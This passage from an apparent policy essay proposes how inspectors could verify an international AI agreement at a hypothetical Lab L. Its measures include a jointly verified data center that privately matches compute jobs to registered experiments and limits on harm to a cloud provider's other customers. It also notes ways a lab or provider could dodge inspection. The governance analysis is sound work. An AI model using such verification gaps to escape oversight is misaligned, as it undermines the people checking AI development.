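L and the inspectors could disagree about where remote reading should take place. L would not want its code on a computer in a rival country, and the inspectors would not trust an analysis that L ran on its own machines.

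*Verification for International AI Governance*, the July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a shared data center to solve this problem. Both sides would verify the center's hardware and code, and the center would run computations that keep the data private. The report pairs the center with simple verification devices inside ordinary data centers.

For Lab L, the process might work like this:

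1. State A and the inspectors agree on a program that compares job records with registered experiments.
2. Both sides check the program and the machines that will run it.
3. L and P send their records to the center in encrypted form, and the machines decrypt them only while the program runs.
4. The program reports that one job of 48,000 chip-hours has no matching registration, and the center deletes the records. The originals stay under P's lock and L's preservation order.

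The center could end a deadlock like the one in the software dispute, where no reviewer could lawfully compare the American and Chinese code anywhere. Both companies could have sent their programs to the center and received only a list of similar passages. They would still have needed permission to export the code, so a shared center would also need a treaty clause that lifts blocking laws.

Building the center would be difficult. It would hold secrets from several frontier labs, making it an attractive target for spies, and both sides would have to trust chips that one of them probably designed. The Oxford report judges that states could not yet verify rules about data center computations this way, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. It reaches that conclusion even assuming that labs can train models across many small sites and that rules may apply to secret government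 work.

The center would be better at checking numbers than judging purposes. A program can find an unmatched job in seconds, but to decide whether an agent chose the experiment, the center would have to interpret the transcript, probably with the help of another AI model that both sides trusted. Inspectors should treat that model's answer as a reason to read the transcript themselves, under managed access at L's offices.

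### Protecting P's other customers

An inspection of Lab L could also harm companies unconnected to the lab. In 2011, the FBI took servers from a data center in Virginia where DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, rented space. DigitalOne said the agents were interested in one customer but had removed equipment that dozens used. Several unrelated websites went offline.

The machines used in L's experiment would be fairly easy to separate from those of other customers. The experiment's 8,000 chips filled 1,000 whole servers, so other customers probably had no work on them that night. Storage is harder to separate because one disk can hold blocks from many customers' files. The lock avoids this problem by protecting files by account and leaving every disk in place, so a hospital that rents from P could still use and delete its own records.

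L's own customers need similar protection. People may have a legal right to have their conversations with L's models deleted, and a lock on all of L's files would prevent that. The order should therefore cover only research storage, which L would have to keep separate from customer data beforehand.

The chemical convention has useful rules for limiting disruption. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, may not document information clearly unrelated to the inspection, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. When they monitor the exits, they may not unreasonably delay the site's normal work. Sensitive documents they need for only one facility can stay locked up there.

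In P's hall, the inspectors could watch P's staff search the records, with a number replacing each unrelated customer's name. A dishonest provider could abuse this by labeling some of L's chips as a hospital's. To reduce the risk, the inspectors could pick a few of the numbered customers at random, and an independent auditor could confirm that each one existed and had used the machines.

L might also mix its research with other customers' work to give P a reason to refuse access. An agreement could prevent this by requiring declared labs to rent whole servers for research and to keep research files in separate storage. Large jobs already use whole servers, so the rule would mainly affect small experiments, which would cost somewhat more.

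Some customers could still lose money if an inspection interrupted their service. When a state abuses its right to a challenge inspection, the Executive Council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. An AI agreement could extend that rule to the losses of P's other customers, and pay for those losses from a common fund when the accusation was reasonable.
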